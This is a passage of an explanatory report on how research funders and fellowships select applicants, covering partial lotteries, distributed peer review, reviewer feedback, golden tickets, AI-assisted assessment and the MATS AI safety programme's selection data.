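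When the draw comes after the review, applicants seem to save little time. In New Zealand, 75 per cent of those who answered Liu and colleagues' survey said the draw had not changed how long they spent on their application, while 16 per cent said they had spent less time and 5 per cent more. Respondents estimated that a typical application took ten days' work. This is only weak evidence against the hope that a draw makes people polish less. As the yearly figures show, Explorer applicants mainly had to get past a strict panel, and contest theory predicts that they would still work hard to do so. The survey also relied on memory and had no comparison group that applied without a draw.

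Whether a lottery reduces reviewers' work depends on what else the funder changes. RoRI reports that the draw spared the Volkswagen jury some difficult choices but did not reduce its workload. Staff at the New Zealand funder reported less administration in a recent round. The British Academy hoped that a simple check against a standard would reduce its assessors' work, but they now have many more applications to check. If the number of grants stays the same, a 70 per cent increase in applicants cuts each person's chance by about 40 per cent, so more people write applications that fail.

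### What applicants and reviewers thought

The Health Research Council invited 325 Explorer applicants to take a survey, and 126 replied. Of those, 63 per cent accepted the draw for Explorer grants, 25 per cent did not and the rest were unsure. Respondents were more divided about using draws for other kinds of grant, with 40 per cent in favour and 37 per cent against. Several suggested funding excellent applications outright and drawing lots only among the rest, as the Volkswagen Foundation did.

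Winners liked the draw more, and a larger share of them replied to the survey. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61 per cent of winners replied, and 78 per cent of those who did accepted the draw. Of the applicants whom the panel had rejected, 24 per cent replied, and 44 per cent of those accepted it. If every group had replied at the same rate, and each group's mix of answers had stayed the same, support in those years would have been about 50 per cent instead of 55.

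The answers from the 2019 applicants are more informative, because these applicants replied before learning their results and their response rate was 68 per cent. Subtracting the earlier respondents from the totals leaves 50 people from 2019, of whom 37 (74 per cent) accepted the draw. Support among applicants may therefore be higher than the headline figure, but it is probably lower among researchers in general, since those who strongly dislike lotteries can avoid a scheme that uses one.

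The Volkswagen Foundation's evaluators surveyed only winners, and the foundation did not tell them whether the jury or the lottery had chosen them. Nine in ten thought partial randomisation promoted equal opportunities, but 56 per cent worried it might select weaker projects and 48 per cent that it might harm winners' reputations. In the foundation's *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot*, the evaluators linked the favourable reaction partly to the grants' small size and short duration. One of them, Dagmar Simon, later told Knoke that winners escaped stigma mainly because the foundation was so well regarded, and that a less well-known funder might have had a different experience.

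About 50 per cent of Freiraum's applicants preferred the lottery-first design, and 48 per cent preferred ordinary review with the same overall chance of success. Most liked the lighter workload, but only 35 per cent thought the draw fairer, and only 25 per cent expected it to improve the quality of the funded projects. Reviewers were also split, 52 to 48, and said the proposals were about as good as they had expected. Their opinion is weak evidence about quality, because Luebber and colleagues were not allowed to read the proposals themselves.

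*Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a small trial at the University of Leeds, which was distributing money for projects to improve its research culture. Pairs of reviewers marked each application yes or no on six criteria. Of 26 new applications, six met every criterion and were funded without a draw, 14 failed, and the other six entered a draw for what turned out to be a single award.

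Twelve of the 31 applicants commented. Seven said the draw had not influenced their decision to apply, and three said it had put them off. One of the three disliked the idea that a lower-scoring proposal might win while theirs lost. Some reviewers found yes-or-no answers too blunt. One realised that every application they let into the draw would reduce the others' chances, so a reviewer with a favourite had a reason to be strict with its competitors.

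Leeds had also planned to check the winners' gender, race, disability and career stage, and to repeat the draw if it favoured a privileged group. It did not need to repeat the draw. But a funder that can reject a draw because of who won is no longer leaving the result entirely to chance. A funder that wants a balanced set of winners would do better to set rules for this beforehand, for example by holding separate draws for different groups.

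### Why a decisive trial is difficult

A funder could test whether draws choose better research than panels do by randomly assigning fundable applications to a draw or a panel and comparing the results. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a trial would require at a large British funder of health research.

Stafford and colleagues wanted a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the benefit to patients. This would require 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds. With 180 suitable applications a year, the funder would need 7.3 years to award the grants. If the research then took ten years to finish and reach patients, the results would arrive in about year 17. Stafford and colleagues think the trial might add only about £1 million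 to the funder's costs, since the funder would spend the grant money anyway.

Even this trial would probably be too small to detect the effect. In the earlier example, with ten outright winners and a draw among the next twenty, the drawn winners' average merit was 0.12 standard deviations below that of the ten people who would have won on scores. Detecting a difference that small would require about 11 times as many projects, nearly 3,000, which the same funder would take some 80 years to award. Several funders could run the trial together, but Stafford and colleagues warn that funders attract different applicants and define partial randomisation differently.

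Researchers can learn about applicants and reviewing much sooner than about funded projects, because a call with 100 applications might involve 300 investigators and produce 400 reviews but only ten awards. Stafford and colleagues also suggest shadow experiments, in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and calculates who would have won in a draw. This would show at little cost how a draw would change the mix of winners from a given set of applications, but it would miss any change in who applies, which accounted for most of the effect at the British Academy.

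### The British government's assessment

Several British funders have tried draws. Davies and Ingram list two Natural Environment Research Council schemes, Exploring the Frontiers and Pushing the Frontiers, but report no results for either. The council hoped the schemes would produce more diverse winners and a simpler application process. In 2023 the charity Wellcome used a draw to distribute money for research culture, randomising only the middle group of applications.

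The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that tests ways of funding research, ran simulations and trials of draws among fundable applications near the budget cut-off. In its June 2025 report, *A year in metascience (2025)*, the unit concluded that the evidence was insufficient to call partial randomisation a highly impactful and effective tool.

In *Metascience comes of age*, Coe summarises its reasoning. Deciding which applications should enter the draw is itself slow and difficult. And if reviewers can rank two applications, even 0.2 marks apart, that suggests some difference between them. A funder that ignores a gap of 0.2 would have to explain why it does not also ignore a gap of one mark or ten.

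The practical objection is a good one, since Swiss panels had trouble identifying ties by eye, so the SNSF turned to a statistical model. The objection about small gaps is weaker. A funder can use its reviewers' disagreements to estimate how large a gap would often arise by luck, and draw lots only below that size. As the earlier worked example showed, ignoring such gaps loses very little merit.

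The unit's conclusion fits the Swiss experience with tie-break lotteries. A method that affects about 4 per cent of applicants cannot do much good or harm. The conclusion applies less clearly to a scheme like the British Academy's, in which every award depends on a draw and many more people applied after it began. It is not known whether the additional applicants brought better research or only more competition.

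UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, has put its effort elsewhere. UKRI's *Position statement* had earlier named partial randomisation among the new approaches it was exploring. But when UKRI announced eight measures for its grant assessment from October 2026, partial randomisation was not among them. The measures, also set out in UKRI's *Improving the funding service*, are to:

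- work with research organisations to limit applications to popular calls;
- concentrate money for government priorities on larger and longer grants;
- let the staff in charge of each call choose a suitable assessment method;
- interview applicants, or otherwise check them in person, for riskier awards;
- make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another;
- test whether staff can reject weak applications before expert review;
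- try scoring that gives explicit weights to excellence and to the aims of the call;
- explore assessment with AI, starting with past applications whose outcomes are known.

UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. A draw held after full peer review would save little time, because reviewers would still read every application. But staff can choose between methods under the third measure, so individual calls could presumably still use a draw.

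## Making review more reliable without a lottery

A funder can make its scores more reliable by collecting more independent reviews of each application. The evidence for this is much stronger than for training reviewers or for golden tickets, which let one reviewer overrule the rest. The main difficulty is finding enough reviewers.

### What extra reviewers add

The UK Metascience Unit measured the gain from adding reviewers when it awarded 18 early-career fellowships for research on how AI is changing science. It used distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's applications, so each application had many more scores than usual. The ICC was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine.

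The reliabilities of 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine are almost certainly those of average scores, since adding reviewers does not make any single reviewer more consistent. They also fit the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives similar single-reviewer reliabilities for both, 0.18 and 0.21. These applicants therefore agreed with each other about as well as reviewers at many other funders do.

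The next table assumes a single-rater reliability of 0.2 and a programme that funds one applicant in five. Merit is given in standard deviations above the average applicant and calculated under the same assumptions as in the earlier comparison of lotteries.

| Reviewers per application | Reliability of the average | Winners whom a second group would choose again | Winners' average merit |
|---|---|---|---|
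| 3 | 0.43 | 40% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 47% | 1.04 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 56% | 1.16 |
| 18 | 0.82 | 66% | 1.27 |

Going from three reviewers to nine raises the winners' average merit by 27 per cent. In the earlier example, drawing half the awards by lottery from twice as many applicants lowered average merit by about 7 per cent, so the number of reviewers probably matters more than whether the funder holds a narrow draw. But even with nine reviewers, a second group of nine would replace 44 per cent of the winners.

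Wang cites a less encouraging result from Sorrell and colleagues, who used 1,561 outside reviews of 280 applications to predict a funding board's decisions. Using more than four reviewers hardly improved their predictions. But a board's decisions depend partly on luck, which limits how well any number of reviews can predict them.

The bigger obstacle is the number of reviews needed. With nine reviews per application instead of three, NIH would need 315,000 written reviews for a round of 35,000 applications, up from 105,000. Coe notes that funders already struggle to recruit reviewers and would find it exceptionally hard to get nine for each application.

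### Applicants as reviewers

Distributed peer review avoids the problem of recruiting reviewers because applicants review each other's proposals, so every application supplies at least one reviewer. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009) proposed it for allocating telescope time. Each applicant would rank a few proposals from the same subfield, and the observatory would merge the rankings into one list. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues tried a version at the European Southern Observatory and found the results statistically the same as a traditional panel's (*Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, 2020).

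Under UKRI's (2025) rules for the British fellowships, each applicant had four weeks to review about eight applications. Anyone who missed the deadline lost their own chance of a fellowship. UKRI ranked applications by their average score, with a draw to settle any ties. The Metascience Unit reports that assessment took about three months less than in a typical UKRI call, a saving of 53 to 65 per cent. Other calls differ in size and subject, but much of the saving came from not having to recruit outside reviewers or convene a panel.

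Many applicants doubted that their competitors would be suitable judges. Coe reports that 66.2 per cent of those surveyed strongly or very strongly disagreed that the process would give them appropriate reviewers. Their doubt was reasonable, because UKRI did not match reviewers to applications by expertise. Applicants still seem to have valued the experience, as 84 per cent of those surveyed said it had expanded their knowledge of the field and 88 per cent said it had improved their grant writing. It will take years to find out whether they chose good fellows.

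Applicants also have a reason to mark one another down, because they are competing for the same awards. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 awards and each reviews eight others. On average, only one or two of those eight will be among the top 20, and the reviewer doesn't know which. But giving a rival a 1 instead of a 4 would lower the rival's average by almost 0.4 points, enough to affect the outcome near the funding line.

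UKRI's main protection is to divide the applicants into two pools, with each pool reviewing the other. This works only if the funder ranks the pools separately and fixes the number of awards for each in advance. If it merged them into one list, applicants could still improve their own chances by giving low scores to the other pool. Separate rankings have a small drawback, because the best 20 applicants will seldom divide evenly between the pools, and one or two of them will typically lose to weaker applicants in the other pool.

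UKRI also avoids assigning two applicants to review each other, and its moderators look for harsh scores given without reasons. An applicant who gives such scores can be disqualified.

### The same proposals before a panel and before the applicants

The Volkswagen Foundation ran the most informative trial, in which all 140 proposals submitted to an interdisciplinary call went through both distributed review and the foundation's usual panel (Butters, Marshall and colleagues, 2025, *Applicants as reviewers*). In the distributed version, 323 applicants reviewed four or five proposals each. The foundation left out extreme scores before averaging, which limits the damage one hostile reviewer can do.

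The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose 11, but only three were on both lists. Random choices would have shared fewer than one on average. The two procedures overlapped more on which proposals deserved a closer look. According to *The Case for Distributed Peer Review in Research* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025), nine of the applicants' ten choices were among the 70 on the foundation's shortlist, and eight were among the 42 that the panel discussed. If the ten had been picked at random, about five would have been on the shortlist and about three among those discussed.

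Noise alone could explain the small overlap, though applicants and panels might also value different things. Differences between proposals accounted for only 8.87 per cent of the variation in applicants' scores, which gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.09. Each proposal had almost ten reviews, so the averages had a reliability of about 0.49. At that reliability, a second round of distributed review with new reviewers would be expected to select only about three of the first round's ten winners. Butters and colleagues estimated 5.49, but like Graves and colleagues they resampled existing scores, which overstates stability.

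Adding reviewers makes a ranking more stable even when they hold different standards, because the average score varies less as the number of reviews grows. About 31 reviews per proposal would bring reliability to 0.75, though each of the 323 reviewers would have had to read 13 proposals. Tom Stafford, who worked on the trial, concludes from the same data that no number of extra reviewers would produce a stable ranking, which is too pessimistic if taken literally. In his commentary, *Distributed Peer Review*, he suspects that reviewers were applying different standards. If so, validity is still in question, because a stable average of many different standards may not measure anything the foundation wanted.

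He also thinks the method suits some calls better than others. Astronomers applying for the same telescope can judge one another's proposals, and so can applicants to an interdisciplinary call who must write for outsiders. In a general call for medical research, many applicants would have no competitor who understood their subject. The British fellowships covered a fairly narrow field, which may be why their reviewers agreed with one another more than the Volkswagen Foundation's did.

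Stafford found no sign of gaming, and reviewers were willing to give rivals the highest scores. But mild gaming would be hard to detect, because a 3 given dishonestly looks the same as a 3 given honestly.

Distributed review was faster than the panel but used more of researchers' time. The Volkswagen Foundation finished it in six weeks, compared with 13 or 14 for the panel. But each proposal took a median of 12.33 hours of reviewing, compared with between 45 minutes and four hours under the panel. Each review of these short proposals took about an hour and a quarter, or five to six hours in total for each reviewer. The foundation says that 83 per cent of funded applicants and 60 per cent of the others felt positive about taking part in such a call again.

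UKRI has since tried combining the two methods. Its *Distributed Peer Review* describes a £5 million call for adventurous biology research, in which applicants' reviews identified the most competitive applications and an expert panel then assessed those. The German results support this order, since applicants and panel agreed much more on the initial sorting than on the winners. A newer call, UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), lets each team nominate up to two members to review, because UKRI accepts that reviewing can be hard for early-career and part-time researchers.

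### Feedback and training

Telling reviewers how their scores compare with everyone else's would cost almost nothing. Hesselberg and colleagues tested the idea in a preregistered trial at Foundation Dam, a Norwegian health funder, where they randomly assigned 42 reviewers to one of two kinds of feedback.

Nineteen reviewers received two individual reports showing how the average and spread of their scores compared with the committee's, and how often they had judged proposals ineligible. The first report arrived two days before the 2018 reviews began and used their 2017 scores. The second arrived ten days before the deadline, when they could still change their scores. The other 23 reviewers were assigned a single general report showing the number of proposals and the distribution of the whole committee's scores.

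Hesselberg and colleagues then compared 2,398 pairs of reviews in which two members of the same group had judged the same proposal.

| | Individual reports, 2017 | Individual reports, 2018 | General report, 2017 | General report, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two scores, out of 10 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Agreement on whether a proposal was eligible | 83% | 84% | 86% | 93% |

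Scores moved closer together in both groups. In the statistical model, the difference between scores shrank by 0.17 points more with individual reports, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.05 points less to 0.42 points more. The trial therefore found no benefit of individual reports for scores, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. Agreement on eligibility improved only in the group with the general report. Hesselberg and colleagues could not explain this and suspect it was an artefact.

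Across all proposals, the reliability of the average score from three reviewers rose from 0.33 in the first year to 0.43 in the second. Both kinds of report may have helped, since the general one also showed reviewers how the committee used the scale. But the reviewers also had another year's experience and a different set of proposals, and every group received feedback, so the trial cannot show how much of the rise, if any, was due to the reports.

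The reports were never likely to have a large effect, because they could correct only reviewers' severity and leniency, which cause a small part of the disagreement. Reviewers would still disagree about what makes a proposal good.

Training could reduce that disagreement by showing reviewers how to interpret and weigh the criteria. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Sattler and colleagues in which agreement among people who watched an 11-minute video reached an ICC of 0.89, compared with 0.61 among people who received only written information. But the participants matched ready-made descriptions to points on a scale, which is much easier than judging a real proposal. In a survey of 57 funding organisations, only 9 per cent of reviewers had received any formal training.

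### Golden tickets

Unlike adding reviewers, a golden ticket lets one reviewer's opinion outweigh the average. Advocates argue that panels prefer proposals nobody objects to, so a safe idea that everybody quite likes beats an unusual one with a single passionate supporter. Wang reports that the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one golden ticket since 2017, and that NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials.

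Panels would have many chances to use them. In four sections of a Swiss call, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals had at least one vote above the funding line.

However, the standard model of review gives no reason to expect a benefit from golden tickets. That model assumes every reviewer sees the same quality with some random error, so scores of 9, 5 and 5 contain the same information about an application's quality as scores of 7, 6 and 6. Golden tickets can select better applications than average scores do only if the enthusiastic reviewer has noticed something real that the others missed.

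Wang looked for signs of this in the rejected conference papers described earlier. To find papers with a lone supporter, Wang measured how far the highest score was above the second-highest, adjusting for the paper's average score and number of reviewers. Wang then used each rule to fill the same number of extra places, equal to 10 per cent of the papers accepted each year. The table compares the chosen papers' citations after two years with those expected from a lottery among all the rejected papers.

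| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Lone supporter | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

A single high score predicted citations, but mainly because papers with a high score tend to have good averages too. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers from the same year with identical averages and equal numbers of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a score high enough for acceptance. These papers ranked only 0.17 points higher than their matches (−2.60 to 2.76).

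Wang counts two rules as equivalent if they differ by less than five points, a margin chosen after seeing preliminary results. By that standard, choosing papers with a lone supporter was equivalent to a lottery when there were places for 10 per cent more papers. With places for 5 per cent more, the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the two were equivalent.

These results count against treating an unusually high score as a sign of hidden quality, but they are weaker evidence against real golden tickets. A reviewer who can use only one ticket may save it for a proposal they feel strongly about, and a score of 8 doesn't measure how strongly they feel. The conference also gave reviewers a new alias for each paper, so Wang could not tell a reviewer who especially liked a paper from one who gives every paper high marks. A funder that knows who its reviewers are could make that distinction.

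Citation records were available for only 69.8 per cent of the rejected papers. More importantly, Wang compared average citations over two years, which could easily miss the rare breakthroughs that supporters of golden tickets hope for. A specialist's private knowledge could also be more useful for judging a plan than for judging a finished paper.

Discretion may work better when the person using it has read all the reviews. Wang cites Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research where programme directors choose the projects. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant harm to projects' short-term performance. A funder could test golden tickets by giving half of the extra awards to reviewers' picks and half to the runners-up, then following both groups.

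### AI-assisted assessment

AI could supply extra reviews much more cheaply than people can. In late 2026, UKRI was still preparing its trial of AI on past applications, which will compare AI's assessments with the actual decisions. UKRI intends to keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

The Open University's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a related project that also uses both funded and unfunded UKRI applications. The researchers planned to test language models in four roles: rejecting weak proposals early, acting as a third reviewer, summarising the human reviews, and scoring individual criteria such as originality. They aimed to deliver their main output by October 2026.

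The use of AI is more restricted in live assessment. Under UKRI's rules of August 2026, reviewers may use generative AI to improve the wording of a review, but may not enter any part of an application into it or ask it to evaluate one. The rules for the earlier fellowships had banned its use in reviewing altogether.

Tests on other kinds of research document are encouraging. *Just Ask the Model* found that the best models' ratings of research papers agreed with experts' ratings about as well as experts agreed with one another, even though each model received only the paper, a scoring guide and a single prompt. This may not carry over to grant applications, because reviewers have to predict results that a paper would already contain.

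AI can also help choose the human reviewers. In *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, Stafford (2026) reports a test on 441 submissions to a conference about research on research. A language model compared each abstract with the reviewers' keywords, and its match scores predicted how well suited reviewers felt to judge the submissions they had read. Better matching might reassure the applicants who distrusted distributed review, but it may not make scores more reliable, since the experts in Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson's study agreed with each other no more than other reviewers did.

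If a model were as good as a human reviewer and its errors were independent of theirs, adding it to a panel of three people would raise the reliability of the average score from 0.43 to 0.50. Running the same model nine times would help less than adding nine reviewers, because it would repeat most of its mistakes. Having one model score every application would at least prevent some applicants from being unlucky enough to get a harsher reviewer than others. But any bias in the model would affect the whole call, and applicants could revise their drafts until a similar model scored them highly.

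Past decisions are also an awkward standard for judging AI. In the earlier example of a programme that funds one applicant in five, two human panels would agree on only 77 per cent of decisions, so a model that agreed with one panel at that rate would be doing as well as a second panel. A much higher rate could mean that the model's training data included the results, since funders publish the projects they support.

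## How AI safety programmes choose people, and how well it works

MATS is a ten-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. Its records suggest that it can screen out many applicants whom mentors would not want, but that applications reveal much less about which admitted fellows will do well.

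### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

In earlier rounds, each mentor chose applicants separately. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered written questions for 13 mentors and got interviews with three. The applicant accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had not answered.

For its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally before mentors saw them. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short, and 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria. In the largest track, empirical research, the formula was:

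score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution mark, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent. MATS multiplied the research mark by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was adjacent to the work they were applying for, and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant given 3 for everything would score 3.0 overall with directly relevant experience and 2.4 with distant experience.

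Successful applicants then applied to streams, each led by one or more mentors, who could set work tests and hold interviews before ranking the people they wanted. The overview by MATS (2026) says about 600 people reached this stage, but MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 804 across all tracks. The lower figure probably refers to the empirical track alone, which had 638. Mentors ranked 189 people, and MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants.

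MATS has so few places that even a fairly reliable process would often choose different people if repeated. At a reliability of 0.5, only about a quarter of the fellows would be selected again. MATS's actual reliability is unknown because its analysis gives no figure for how closely two reviewers of the same applicant agree. MATS could probably estimate this agreement, since applicants who reached the mentors applied to between eight and nine streams on average.

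The analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author, but MATS staff or people working closely with them evidently produced it. It draws on MATS's application records and mentors' ratings, recommends changes for the next cohort, and credits some of the scoring to Sanyu, who, according to MATS, runs the application process. Its technical notes mention an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's language model, so an AI assistant probably did part of the work. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are more reliable.

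### The coding test

Many applicants to the seventh through ninth MATS cohorts took the same commercial coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission and with the ratings mentors later gave fellows. The AUC here measures how well the test separated successful applicants from unsuccessful ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

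| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Applicants who did well on the test were more likely to get in, but they did not later get better ratings. Each cohort is too small to show much by itself. Across all three, the correlation between test scores and later ratings was about −0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

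Range restriction explains part of this, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Selecting on several criteria weakens the correlation further. People admitted with poor coding scores usually had another strength, such as an impressive research record, so the weaker coders among the fellows tend to be better in other ways.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose MATS admits the top 12 per cent of applicants on an overall impression, which correlates at 0.4 with the coding test and at between 0.4 and 0.6 with later performance. The test would then predict admission with an AUC of about 0.71. If the test correlated at 0.2 with performance among all applicants, the correlation among fellows would be only 0 to 0.08. If it correlated at 0.3 among all applicants, the correlation among fellows would be 0.13 to 0.19, which is hard to reconcile with MATS's data.

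The test may therefore be slightly useful across the whole pool and nearly useless for choosing between strong applicants. MATS recommends dropping it or giving it less weight. That makes sense for the final choice, but the data cannot show whether the test helps to exclude people who program badly. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* also reports that 14 people advanced in 2026 because of their coding scores despite falling short on the main score. Mentors ranked five of these 14, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the ordinary way. The numbers are small, and being ranked by a mentor does not mean that someone went on to do well.

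In 2021 Yale's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, reported a similar result for its student fellowship. The group found that its scores for applicants had not predicted how engaged they later became, and it then questioned whether it should be so selective.

Range restriction could explain the Yale result, since the group could follow only people it had admitted. In the earlier example of a funder supporting the best-scored fifth, range restriction reduced a correlation of 0.4 to 0.2. A study would need nearly 200 fellows to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, far more than a student group is likely to have. The Yale result is a reason to doubt fine distinctions between admitted fellows, but it is weak evidence about the people the group turned away. Engagement with a student group is also a different outcome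 from research ability.

### What an application reveals

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines features of each application to predict mentors' ratings. For the seventh cohort, these were the coding score, education and counts of relevant skills. For the next two cohorts, MATS added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

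MATS writes that these features explained less than 25 per cent of the variance in ratings, but in its own table the figure is above 25 per cent for two of the three cohorts. The table below also gives the figures after the standard correction for the number of predictors, assuming five predictors in the seventh cohort and nine in the later ones.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | After the correction |
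|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 24% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 12% |

The correction matters because, with only 60 fellows, nine random predictors would appear to explain about 15 per cent of the variance. The sample sizes are also uncertain, since MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* gives 37, 58 and 55 for the same analysis.

The four reviewers' scores predict mentors' ratings better than these figures might suggest. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that the scores explain 16 per cent of the variance in those ratings in the eighth cohort and 18 per cent in the ninth. Both fall to 12 per cent after the correction, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. Among funded NIH grants, the correlation between scores and citations is only about 0.09. The comparison is loose, because a mentor's opinion after ten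 weeks should be easier to predict than citations years later. It is also unclear when reviewers scored the eighth cohort, whose mentors still chose fellows separately. If the reviewers did so after the programme began, they may have known how some fellows were doing.

MATS also had a language model read the same people's CVs and count the skills each person was familiar with, had applied or had mastered. Those counts explained 5 and 6 per cent of the variance, or about 1 per cent after the correction. This was a simplified version of the 2026 scoring, so the result does not show that human reviewers do better than the full system. The tenth cohort had just started when MATS did the analysis, and nobody had yet rated its fellows.

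MATS concludes that applications can help identify people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". The small samples support the claim about ranking better than they support any exact percentage. The claim about identifying people unlikely to succeed is harder to test, because rejected applicants never receive a rating.

### How well the screening worked

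MATS can at least check whether mentors wanted the applicants its central score favoured. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whom mentors would rank among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, and 0.68 among the 791 who applied to streams.

Range restriction lowers the second figure. The first is too high because the central score largely decided who could apply to mentors, and mentors could rank only the people who reached them. The next table divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score, and its last column includes only those who got through to mentors.

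| Central score | Reached the mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Ranked, among those who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 1% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Highest fifth | Almost 100% | 29% | 29% |

The score clearly helps predict whom mentors want. But mentors also ranked some people with low scores, including 11 per cent of a group of 118 whom MATS had added to the pool. MATS did not choose these people at random, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many of the rejected applicants mentors would have liked.

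The language model also advised mentors on whether each applicant suited their stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended advancing the applicant in 97.7 per cent of the cases where a mentor later ranked them, only modestly above the 91 per cent it recommended overall. Its stronger recommendations were more useful. Mentors ranked 5.9 per cent of the applicants it strongly recommended, 2.1 per cent of those it mildly recommended and 0.7 per cent of those it advised against. Mentors could see this advice, so some of the agreement may come from their following it.

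A better test would use a measure of ability that is independent of the central score. Anthropic and OpenAI set one, a five-hour research-engineering task, for applicants to their joint stream. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the results of the 87 people who finished it correlated with the central score at 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which again weakens the correlation. The central score may separate strong applicants from weak ones, but these results give no evidence that it can rank the strong ones.

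A written test of research judgement may capture something the central score misses. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that, among 393 people, the test predicted whom mentors ranked about as well as the central score did, with an AUC of 0.63 compared with 0.62. The two scores were nearly uncorrelated (0.03), so together they should predict mentors' choices better than either does alone. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of people in the test's top grade and 12 per cent of those in the bottom grade. MATS marked another 24 people as having cheated, apparently with AI. On average, they scored as highly as people in the top grade, but mentors ranked only three of them.

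### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variance in these ratings, depending on the cohort. This implies an average correlation between the ratings of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

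MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. Another possible explanation is that people who are good at research tend to know more about AI safety. The data cannot separate these explanations because the same mentor gives all four ratings. Either way, ratings like these are a poor basis for predicting research skill separately from motivation.

Errors in mentors' ratings also make applications look less informative than they are. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow correlated at 0.5, a predictor that correlates at 0.35 with one mentor's rating would correlate at about 0.49 with the average rating from a very large number of mentors. MATS does not report how well two mentors agree about a fellow, so the size of the correction is unknown.

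Which fellows did well depends on how success is measured. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and separate reviewers grade it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and hardly at all with whether fellows later published. A programme that selected for good research plans would probably admit different people from one that selected for high mentor ratings.

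Reviewers' scores for an applicant's past publications were the most consistent signal, predicting both mentors' ratings and later publications. As with the German fellowships discussed earlier, this may be partly because people who have published before go on publishing. References from AI safety organisations added less. Mentors rated fellows with such a reference 0.33 points higher out of 10, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, but the references did not improve predictions once the reviewers' four scores were known.

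Some critics within the field think MATS is selecting for the wrong qualities. They say that recent fellows may be better machine-learning researchers, but that many show little interest in why AI could threaten humanity's survival or in understanding deeply how intelligence works. MATS argues that mentors increasingly want people who can run experiments, and that strategic judgement can be learned on the job. Mentors' ratings cannot settle the dispute, because mentors judge fellows on the qualities they were already looking for.

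The ratings have not changed much over time either. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the sixth to ninth cohorts, and concludes that partly centralising review in the ninth brought no visible jump. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25 per cent in the eighth cohort to 40 per cent in the ninth, more than chance would usually produce. But MATS calculated the overall rating differently in the ninth cohort, and different mentors may have used the scale differently, so better selection is only one possible explanation.

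### Do mentors want different people?

A single central score makes most sense if mentors value the same things. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* tested whether they do by estimating how each skill affected the chance that a mentor would rank an applicant, with the other skills held constant. In the table of regression coefficients, a positive number means that mentors were more likely to rank applicants with more of that skill.

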